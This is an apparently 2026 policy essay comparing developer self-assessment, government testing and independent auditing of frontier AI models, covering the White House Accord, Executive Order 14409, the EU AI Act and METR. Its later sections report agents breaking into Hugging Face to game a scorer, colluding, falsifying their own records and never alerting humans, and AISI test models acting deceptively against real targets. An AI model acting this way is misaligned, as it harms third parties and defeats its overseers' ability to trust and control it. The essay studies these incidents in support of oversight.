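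New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have given the state its own standard, though a broad one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to California's law. The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

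A developer can honestly choose a more permissive threshold than the public would, as in the first section's example with invented figures. Disclosure lets outsiders see that choice, but under these laws they can't overrule it.

### The White House Accord

The federal arrangement is looser still. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers in the two-page text. A company's controls monitor what its models can do and how they behave. An internal team checks the controls, and an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure problems get fixed. The accord creates no legal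 duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

The accord set no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are each to form the internal team, announce a roadmap for technical controls and hire an external auditor, though the auditors have no deadline for completing any work. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

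The order of these deadlines is odd because an auditor who starts in December may have no minimum standard to audit against until the end of January. That standard will be the company's own.

The auditor's job is also unclear. In September, the auditor was to assess whether the controls work. In December, the White House said the companies would hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", in a statement quoted by a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor could do much of the first job with records and interviews, while the second seems to require testing models. Neither account of the commitments specifies which models the auditor must cover, whether unreleased ones count, or how much the company must let the auditor see. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its November pilots as living up to the accord. If that is enough,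 a company can substitute a few short projects with separate scopes for what sounds like an audit of its whole system of controls.

Independence is open to interpretation too. Anthropic's own criteria are that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially. Other signatories could choose weaker criteria, and experiments in other industries suggest that payment arrangements alone can change what auditors report. Auditors report their findings to the board committee under the accord. Neither account mentions a duty to publish the findings or show them to the government, so a licensing authority might never hear about a damning audit. METR will publish its risk assessments of Anthropic, but that is an arrangement between the two organizations.

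Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary, argues that a credible market protects auditors who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't. Both writers make their living from audits and would gain from rules that favour established firms, but they are right about the risk. Without a minimum standard, a company can hire the least demanding auditor, and a careful auditor that loses the contract has no standard to cite.

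### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The obvious objection is that companies are judging their own work. American aviation has long allowed something similar, and its worst recent failure led to several official investigations.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft manufacturers do much of its certification work. The manufacturer pays these employees, but they are supposed to act for the regulator. Boeing had about 1,500 people in its programme, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 oversaw them. In October 2018 and March 2019, two of Boeing's new 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. On both flights, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

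*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House transportation committee, concluded that the FAA had delegated too much certification work to Boeing and that conflicts of interest had compromised the work of the Boeing employees authorized to represent the FAA. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS, the plane's flight-control software, and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the representatives knew, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they perceived undue pressure.

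Other investigators put more weight on what the FAA had failed to understand. An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found in 2019 that the agency had too little awareness of MCAS, partly because it had received information about the software in fragments. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful late in development. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the company had not submitted certification documents detailing the change, and that key FAA engineers said they had not known about it. Boeing also admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. But the rest of the failure did not require deception, because the people who knew about the danger worked for a company in a hurry, and the regulators who could stop the aircraft didn't know what to ask.

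Defenders of delegation reply that the regulator could never do the work alone. Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told senators in March 2019 that doing all the delegated work in-house would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. An expert committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that delegation was sound and that the FAA should keep it. The FAA had also relied on delegation throughout the decades in which American air travel became very safe, so two crashes don't show that government engineers would have done better overall.

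The staffing argument is probably stronger for AI, where fewer people have the skills and developers pay them far more than a government can. The safety record doesn't carry over, because AI developers have no comparable history. They also have more freedom than Boeing had. Boeing's representatives tested aircraft against federal standards and owed a duty to the FAA, which could take back any task. Under SB 53 the developer writes both the thresholds and the tests, and under the accord the auditor reports to the developer's board.

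Developers can rate their own models harshly, as OpenAI did when it rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical. But OpenAI released the model anyway, so the rating hurt it less than a ban would have. Anthropic's launch-day summary of AISI's jailbreak is less reassuring, because it was much milder than Anthropic's own system card.

Congress responded to the crashes by keeping delegation but changing its terms. A December 2020 law requires the FAA to approve the individual representatives, forbids companies to interfere with them, and bars the agency from delegating the review of critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. To comply with that last rule, the FAA must keep enough of its own engineers to understand the most dangerous parts of an aircraft. Neither SB 53 nor the accord reserves any part of testing for a public body.

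## The case for tests written and run by government

A government agency that tests an AI model earns nothing when the model goes on sale. Because of failures like Boeing's, supporters of public testing want testers whose jobs don't depend on a launch date. An agency has its own interests, but they differ from the developer's, so it is less likely to make mistakes that favor the developer.

Governments also know things that companies don't. An intelligence agency may know which control systems a hostile state is trying to break into, and it can test whether a model would help. Nuclear weapons are probably the clearest example, because so much of the design knowledge is classified that a company can't lawfully write a full set of test questions or mark the answers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISI, describes one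 arrangement for such testing in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI's agreements with developers allow for testing in classified environments, and experts from other agencies take part through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce.

A public body can also put rival models through the same test. In April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. DeepSeek's own figures put it roughly level with American models that were two months old. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put it about eight months behind. CAISI had committed to its nine benchmarks in advance, and two used questions that were not public. On one of these, which involves rewriting software in a different programming language, DeepSeek scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Their scores were closer on a well-known public science benchmark,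 at 90% and 96%. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's own result on the science benchmark to check that it had set the model up properly.

To rank the models on one scale, CAISI borrowed a method from school exams. It gave each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumed that the model solves the task with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), then equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in ability. CAISI scaled the results so that every 200 points triples the odds. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task should be about 12.5 times DeepSeek's (3^(460/200)). If DeepSeek solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

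A single ability score is a crude summary. DeepSeek matched GPT-5.5 on one mathematics contest but fell far behind on cyber tasks. An authority worried about cyberattacks should look at the cyber score, which CAISI partly estimated from a subset of the tasks in DeepSeek's case. CAISI is also not neutral about China. Its mission, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes ensuring "U.S. dominance of international SI [super intelligence] standards." But DeepSeek also chose which benchmarks to report, while CAISI committed to its own set in advance, which guards against picking flattering ones.

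The last argument is that a legislature can require a developer to hand over a model, which no private evaluator can do. Outsiders learned everything they knew about Fable 5 before its launch because Anthropic let them test it. A legislature can also hold the agency that runs the tests to account.

### How the British and American institutes work

Britain set up its institute within the government's science and technology department in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and gave it its present name in 2025. The American one also began in 2023, under President Biden, as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration turned it into CAISI and this autumn renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

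Neither institute has a legal right to see a model. Both rely on agreements with developers, and CAISI's now cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST says developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Developers receive the results and can change the product in response, but they don't have to.

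AISI works in much the same way, as the Zero Energy test showed, but it publishes much more. It has disclosed, for example, that a configuration error helped the models and that one run failed for technical reasons. CAISI's report on DeepSeek also discloses its settings and budgets. CAISI allowed one million tokens per cyber task, weighted by type, a cap with the same benefits and limits as AISI's. Outsiders can also repeat the public parts of the test on an open model like DeepSeek, but for an unreleased American model they have to rely on the institute's account.

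### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 offline. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gives the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model meets the threshold after consulting other officials. The Commerce Department, which had been running the government's tests, has only a consulting role.

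The three bodies must also work with developers to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. Under the text, the period ends when those partners get the model, so the public could wait much longer, though news reports often describe it as 30 days before public release.

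The benchmark covers only one danger, cyber ability. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone make a biological weapon would not meet the definition. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that other gaps could open up if a major developer declines to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the problem. It also warns that collecting sensitive details of many models in federal systems would create a target for attackers.

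Section 3(c) provides that nothing in "this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Officials can't cite section 3 as authority for a licence, but the clause doesn't forbid them to require one under another law. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers and states that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. The Commerce Department could therefore use export controls against Anthropic without contradicting the letter of an order the president had just signed, and Anthropic could not have sued under section 3(c).

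### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI released the next major model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. It gave access only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI's announcement said the government had asked for the limited release. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned to open access to everyone. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved the broad launch, which followed the next day. The 13-day delay happened before the framework that was supposed to govern such reviews existed.

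Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline and decided not to publish it. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, which many people had expected to read. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, officials went through it with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

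The public knows about the rulebook's contents only through unnamed sources. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing said neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" was clearly defined. Companies are to submit models as close as possible to launch-ready. A mix of officials, rather than a single agency, reviews each model in a high-security environment, where the developer's own employees have limited access to it.

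If the reports are right, the restriction on employees is the most interesting part, because companies often use a new model internally long before they release it, and most proposals for outside testing don't cover that period. But a review of nearly finished models comes too late to catch anything the model did inside the company before then. The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download. That would exempt the Chinese models that officials worry about most, although a voluntary American review probably could not have covered those anyway.

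### Why analysts call it licensing

Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that developers now need a licence in practice. The government decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Conner argues that these steps amount to a licensing system only when taken together, and that the use of export controls against Anthropic is an implicit threat to the next company that refuses.

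The Center for American Progress is a left-leaning think tank and a frequent critic of the administration, but free-market analysts use the same phrase. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Nolan that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that might be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy. Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects to a president doing it alone under unpublished rules.

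The administration answers that the system is voluntary, and can point to section 3(c) and to the companies that agreed to the framework. In July, the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress and takes no side, also described the order as stopping short of formal licensing.

The central disagreement is over what would happen to a developer that refused a request. Anthropic did not immediately take down a model when officials asked, and it received an export-control order the same day. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to a restriction it plainly disliked. These are only two cases, and OpenAI may have had other reasons to cooperate. Still, a careful company would assume it needs approval, which is enough to make "de facto licensing" a fair description. It is much less clear whether officials set out to build such a system, since most of it looks improvised.

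The secrecy makes the arrangement harder to defend than an ordinary licence, whose criteria applicants can normally read. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question became a practical concern in September, when the White House reportedly asked for new models to be kept from AISI.

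### Article 92 of the EU's AI Act

Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the legal power to evaluate a general-purpose AI model after consulting a board of member-state representatives. The office must have one of two reasons. The first is to check whether the company is complying with the Act, but only if the information the office has already requested is insufficient. The second is to investigate "systemic risks", meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models, in particular after the Act's panel of independent scientists issues a formal alert. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

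The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation, but they must be independent of every AI provider. It can request source code and access to the model through an API (a connection that lets other software use the model) or other technical means. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose and reasons, a deadline, and the fine for refusing, which can reach 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before requesting access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards. If the evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk, and it can restrict or withdraw a model.

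A developer facing such a request would know much more than Anthropic did on 12 June, and could challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice. But Article 92 does not create a licence either. Companies can release a model without the AI Office's approval, and the Act gives the Office no fixed testing period before launch, so the Office can compel access but may get it only once the public is using the model. The Americans see models early, but under an arrangement with no clear legal force.

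The Commission's powers under Article 92 have applied only since 2 August 2026, so there is very little practice to judge them by. Their value will depend partly on how often the AI Office tests models instead of only requesting documents. For ordinary compliance checks, the law makes testing a fallback, and an office with few technical staff could spend a long time on paperwork before testing a model.

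### CAISSI and the White House

The most serious objection to government testing is that the authority may have political or military aims. The US arrangements are open to this objection because the NSA's director decides which models count as dangerous, and the NSA also uses those models. Three days after the June order, a presidential memorandum told the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". An agency that both judges and uses models might be slow to flag a danger in a tool it likes, or quick to flag one in a tool it wants to keep to itself.

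CAISI was supposed to be the civilian alternative and lead the unclassified evaluations, but its leadership has been unstable this year. In April the government removed its new head, the AI researcher Collin Burns, after four days. The Democratic congressman Ro Khanna wrote in a letter that many people blamed the administration's hostility towards Burns' former employer (Khanna, 2026). The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, has been acting director since then, as Axios reported at the time.

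On 8 November the Associated Press reported on what had since happened to the centre. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, said in the story (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026) that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, according to the article. Critics told the Associated Press that they feared political interference in decisions on issues such as cybersecurity and bioweapons, and that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

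The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about CAISSI. It said in a statement that Trump had formally established a Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned a report on risks from his science advisers, and would ensure continued US leadership. An official had given a more direct explanation a month earlier. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, describes a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials, who would report to Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted CAISSI's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI. According to the same report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had himself invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage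 the centre about six months before.

That explanation is plausible. In June the Commerce Department, the NSA, the Treasury and the White House were all involved in the Fable dispute, and they did not obviously agree on the evidence. The Associated Press story also identifies no finding that officials altered. But a change that improves coordination can also reduce independence. CAISSI's favourable view of Fable's safeguards put it at odds with the Commerce Secretary, and a similar finding now could put it at odds with the White House.

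The claim about publishing needs qualification. The halt dates to June, when The Wall Street Journal reported that CAISI had orders to stop publishing its findings on advanced models, but the centre has released several documents since then. It posted an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. In October it joined two security agencies in issuing guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), on what to do when an AI agent escapes control during training or testing. One of the ten practices is to share information publicly. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives a person with a task. The public can comment on the draft until February.

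CAISI still gives guidance on how to test models, but the public learns very little about how American models perform. For instance, outsiders know about its tests of Fable's safeguards only from Anthropic's summary. This considerably weakens the case for government testing, because results that the public gets only through the developer do little to hold that developer to account.

The demand for publication is bipartisan. In June, the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible. Budd (2026) argues that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. Budd also wanted the NSA involved for its skill in cybersecurity. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would go further and put oversight in a civilian agency. Such an agency could still use classified knowledge, because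 people with clearances could write some of the tests, as they can through the TRAINS Taskforce. But civilian status does not guarantee independence. CAISI was already a civilian agency when the administration replaced its leaders and changed its reporting lines without a vote in Congress.

### Secrecy and skills

Officials have good reason to keep test questions and dangerous details secret, because developers could train on published questions and attackers could learn which methods work. The June order also allows officials to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". But publishing which models the framework covers, who reviews them and how long the review takes would probably not make any attack easier. Without that information, neither a developer nor anyone else can tell whether officials have treated it like its rivals. Officials could publish the rules of the process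 immediately, though whether anyone can trust a secret test is a separate problem.

Government testers are short of staff and skills. CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News. The June order came with no new money, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear which organisations would do the technical work of building a benchmark. Supporters of public testing reply that CAISI completed more than 40 evaluations with these resources, and that the NSA has some of the best hackers in the world. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which suggests that at least one developer values its testing.

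More money would not remove every problem. AISI is much better funded, but an accident in July still led it to pause its riskiest cyber tests. It had given the models internet access and turned off their cyber safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos 5 then took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on the software site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. Nolan reports that researchers still don't fully understand why the models turned from the test environment to real targets.

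Private evaluators have had this problem too. In the same period, a setup error by Irregular gave a Meta model internet access during a test, and the model broke into another company's systems. AISI also published its own count of the incidents. If CAISI had a similar accident under its current publishing policy, it is not clear that anyone outside the government and the developer would hear about it.

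## The case for independent evaluators

The June dispute over Fable 5 had no judge whom both sides trusted. A body that neither sold nor licensed the model could have filled that role, because it would not have profited from Fable's return or worked for the government that issued the order. Even a side that is right needs an independent evaluator to convince the other. A clean result could have reassured a suspicious official only if the official thought the evaluator would also have reported a bad one.

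An outside evaluator can also use methods that developers and licensing authorities wouldn't choose. The US benchmark for deciding which models need review covers only cyber ability, and few companies would volunteer to let outsiders study how their managers make safety decisions. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. These auditors would look at the whole company, because a model can cause harm before anyone outside has used it. They would also set their own measures instead of only checking the company's.

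One independent evaluator could also serve several countries. A company that sells its model worldwide answers to many governments, which don't always share access. The White House, for example, reportedly asked developers to keep new models from AISI. A private body that all these governments accepted could test a model once and give each of them the results. This is the weakest part of the case. The June order barred every foreign national from using Anthropic's models, so it would have shut out a foreign evaluator and the foreign staff of an American one. Private evaluators also need the developer's invitation or a legal right of access.

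### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed "frontier AI auditing", in which outside experts use a company's confidential information to verify its safety claims and judge its practices against relevant standards. Several of the co-authors work for evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could get some of the auditing work. The proposal is still useful because it requires auditors to state how much confidence their conclusions deserve, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

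- **AAL-1** matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about one system, for example that a model stayed below a threshold if the company described it accurately.
- **AAL-2** gives the auditor more confidential information and less need to take the company's word. The auditor can then say something about risks across the company, including those from models that only its staff use.
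- **AAL-3** goes further in the same direction, but the auditor still has to allow for the possibility that the company is hiding something important.
- **AAL-4** lets the auditor rule out any deception by the company that would materially change the conclusions.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers, meaning those whose models are no more than a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They don't think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet, so no auditor can currently satisfy an authority that suspects a developer of serious deception.

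Many disputes don't need that much, though. Some concern a single system, such as what Amazon's technique could get out of Fable 5 on harder code. Finding out whether Anthropic knew of worse jailbreaks and hadn't disclosed them would have needed one of the higher levels, because that question concerns the company's honesty.

The proposal would also make audit findings expire when the facts they are based on change. For example, an audit of Fable's launch safeguards would have expired when Anthropic added the new classifier.

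To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose financial ties, use standard contract terms and observe cooling-off periods when they move between auditing and industry. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the US board that oversees the accountants of listed companies. That would answer the question Desai asked about the White House Accord, but someone would first have to set up such a body.

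### Private verifiers with a government licence

Fathom, a non-profit, promotes a design in which the government sets the goal and licenses private bodies to judge whether companies meet it. These independent verification organisations (IVOs) would compete to develop better tests, and the government could revoke their licences. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, prefers this to writing detailed technical standards into law, because capabilities and best practices keep changing. The government also would not have to hire all the testers itself.

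Verifiers' customers are the companies they judge. Competition might produce better tests, but Kalkar and colleagues warn that it might also produce more agreeable verifiers. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants verifiers to be accountable for real-world outcomes. That works well for frequent harms, but catastrophes are rare, so a lax verifier could operate for years before one exposed it. The licensing body would have to inspect the verifier's work instead of waiting for results.

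California has gone furthest among the states. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating IVOs. An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses, but not on terms that depend on the result. Developers don't have to hire an IVO, but they might choose to because an audit that follows a recognised standard counts as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone later sues over harm from the model.

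A companion law, AB 1405, requires a state registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and, from then on, bars unregistered people from doing audits connected with state law. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both measures, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, feared that a separate Californian regime would add to the patchwork of rules.

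Other states are further behind:

- **Virginia:** The law that the governor signed in April tells a legislative commission to study the idea, according to Fathom (2026).
- **Connecticut:** The legislature passed a bill in May that includes a voluntary pilot programme, as Fathom also announced.
- **Ohio:** The Ohio Legislature's *License artificial intelligence risk mitigation organizations* lists a licensing bill as introduced, with no committee action.
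- **Minnesota:** FastDemocracy's *HF 4544* (2026) records that a similar bill went to a House committee on 23 March, with no later action.

The federal FRONTIER Act would make verification compulsory. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain a licensed IVO, which could see the developer's unredacted records at any time. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would also report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent of the industry.

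An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then suspend the model, but only with an order that stated its basis and the conditions for lifting it. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days, and the developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the decision. This would be the only way federal officials could restrict a model on these grounds. In June, Anthropic got a letter without specifics and had no such hearing.

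A verifier may, however, be badly placed to apply the bill's definition of adequate risk mitigation, which is enough mitigation to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier can estimate the probability that a model is dangerous, but weighing the harm against the drawbacks of delay is a value judgement that a private firm has no obvious right to make for everyone else.

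The bill would also stop states from imposing new auditing or verification duties on developers. California's SB 813 imposes none, so it might survive, but the state could not later require verification.

### The EU's external evaluators

The European Union already expects outside testing from companies that sign its Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's duties. The Code's safety chapter, published in July 2025, applies to models that pose systemic risks. Signatories agree to have independent external evaluators test these models, in addition to testing them themselves. The evaluators must not depend on the company for money, operations or management, and the company must not control their conclusions. They also need expertise in the particular risk, good information security and, if they see trade secrets, a confidentiality agreement. The company must give them adequate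 access and time.

There are two exceptions. The first covers a model that is about as safe as, or safer than, one the company already knows well. The older model must have passed the full risk assessment or been on the market before the chapter appeared. The new one must score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk, and there must be no known differences or foreseeable new scenarios that would make it more dangerous. A small, cheap version of an existing model could qualify, but a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, which sets new records in cyberattacks, should not.

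The second exception applies when a company looks for a qualified evaluator and can't appoint one. It has to start looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This is fair to a company that has really tried, since few groups can test for the most serious dangers. But the company judges both whether the applicants are qualified and how much the extra uncertainty matters, so a developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could turn down capable applicants and then give the uncertainty little weight.

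The AI Office can now challenge that, although companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Code doesn't license evaluators, so the Office would have to argue about their qualifications case by case.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

METR, a non-profit that studies what AI agents can do and how they misbehave, carried out the most detailed outside investigation of an AI incident so far this year. The incident happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym on thousands of AI agents that it meant to keep apart. Many of the agents found a way to communicate, and hundreds broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

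The Decoder reports that METR responded by urging AI companies to log such incidents and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate this one. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published four weeks later, describes the terms. OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July. The two agreed on seven questions. Six were close to ones METR had proposed, and OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the design of the test had contributed to the incident. OpenAI was therefore both the client and the subject, although it paid no fee.

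Two METR employees and a researcher from another safety group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI had deactivated the unreleased model behind about 95% of the attack, so the visitors could not query it. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

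METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task but carried on, and METR found none that tried to alert a human. Some had also learned to falsify parts of their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small tests of this.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI first reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. METR concluded that they broke in mostly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because many had been given tasks that were impossible to complete honestly and were looking for a way to trick it. The evidence for this conclusion is fairly weak. Among 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, an AI classifier found interest in the scorer in 97, but also found interest in solutions or other agents'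 records in 89, and METR had no time to check the labels carefully.

The best evidence for using outside evaluators comes from how METR got its data. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts that its own staff had selected. METR tried to trace 15 messages about the attack to the agents that had written them, but could trace only three. It wrote in its draft that it could be missing important events. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 messages, found that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and invited METR back to study a much larger set. METR learned only then that agents had successfully falsified some records. Nothing suggests that OpenAI had hidden this, and it was generous with data once METR asked, but METR had to notice the gap first.

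METR could not establish how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Those questions were out of scope, as were three that a licensing authority would probably want answered first: how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how extensive the security breach was, and how OpenAI planned to prevent another one. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* addresses some of these questions with help from the security firm CrowdStrike, but METR did not see the report before publication or check its claims.

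There was also far too much material for three people to read, so METR gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the attackers. METR caught these agents making mistakes and interpreting the behaviour they reviewed charitably, and it could not rule out that they had lied. OpenAI assured METR that nobody had redacted the transcripts, and METR saw no sign of redaction. This review falls far short of AAL-4 as Brundage and colleagues define it.

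OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published version. For example, it allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report had more than 100. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the cuts removed nothing important to its conclusions. More worryingly, METR acknowledged in a footnote that it depends on good relationships with AI companies, that it didn't want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future, and that these concerns affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its conclusions, and few evaluators would have been so candid. But the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, doesn't depend on airlines to invite it.

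### The dispute over METR's ties

Some White House officials and AI executives think the existing safety groups are too close to the companies they examine. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports the complaints about METR. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR has also hired someone from Anthropic. Critics have singled out people at METR for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members regard advanced AI as a grave danger.

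METR replies that it takes no funding from frontier labs and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. The second point answers the charge that he was on the board while METR was investigating OpenAI. It doesn't resolve the issue for METR's future work on the company, but the investigator could step aside from that work.

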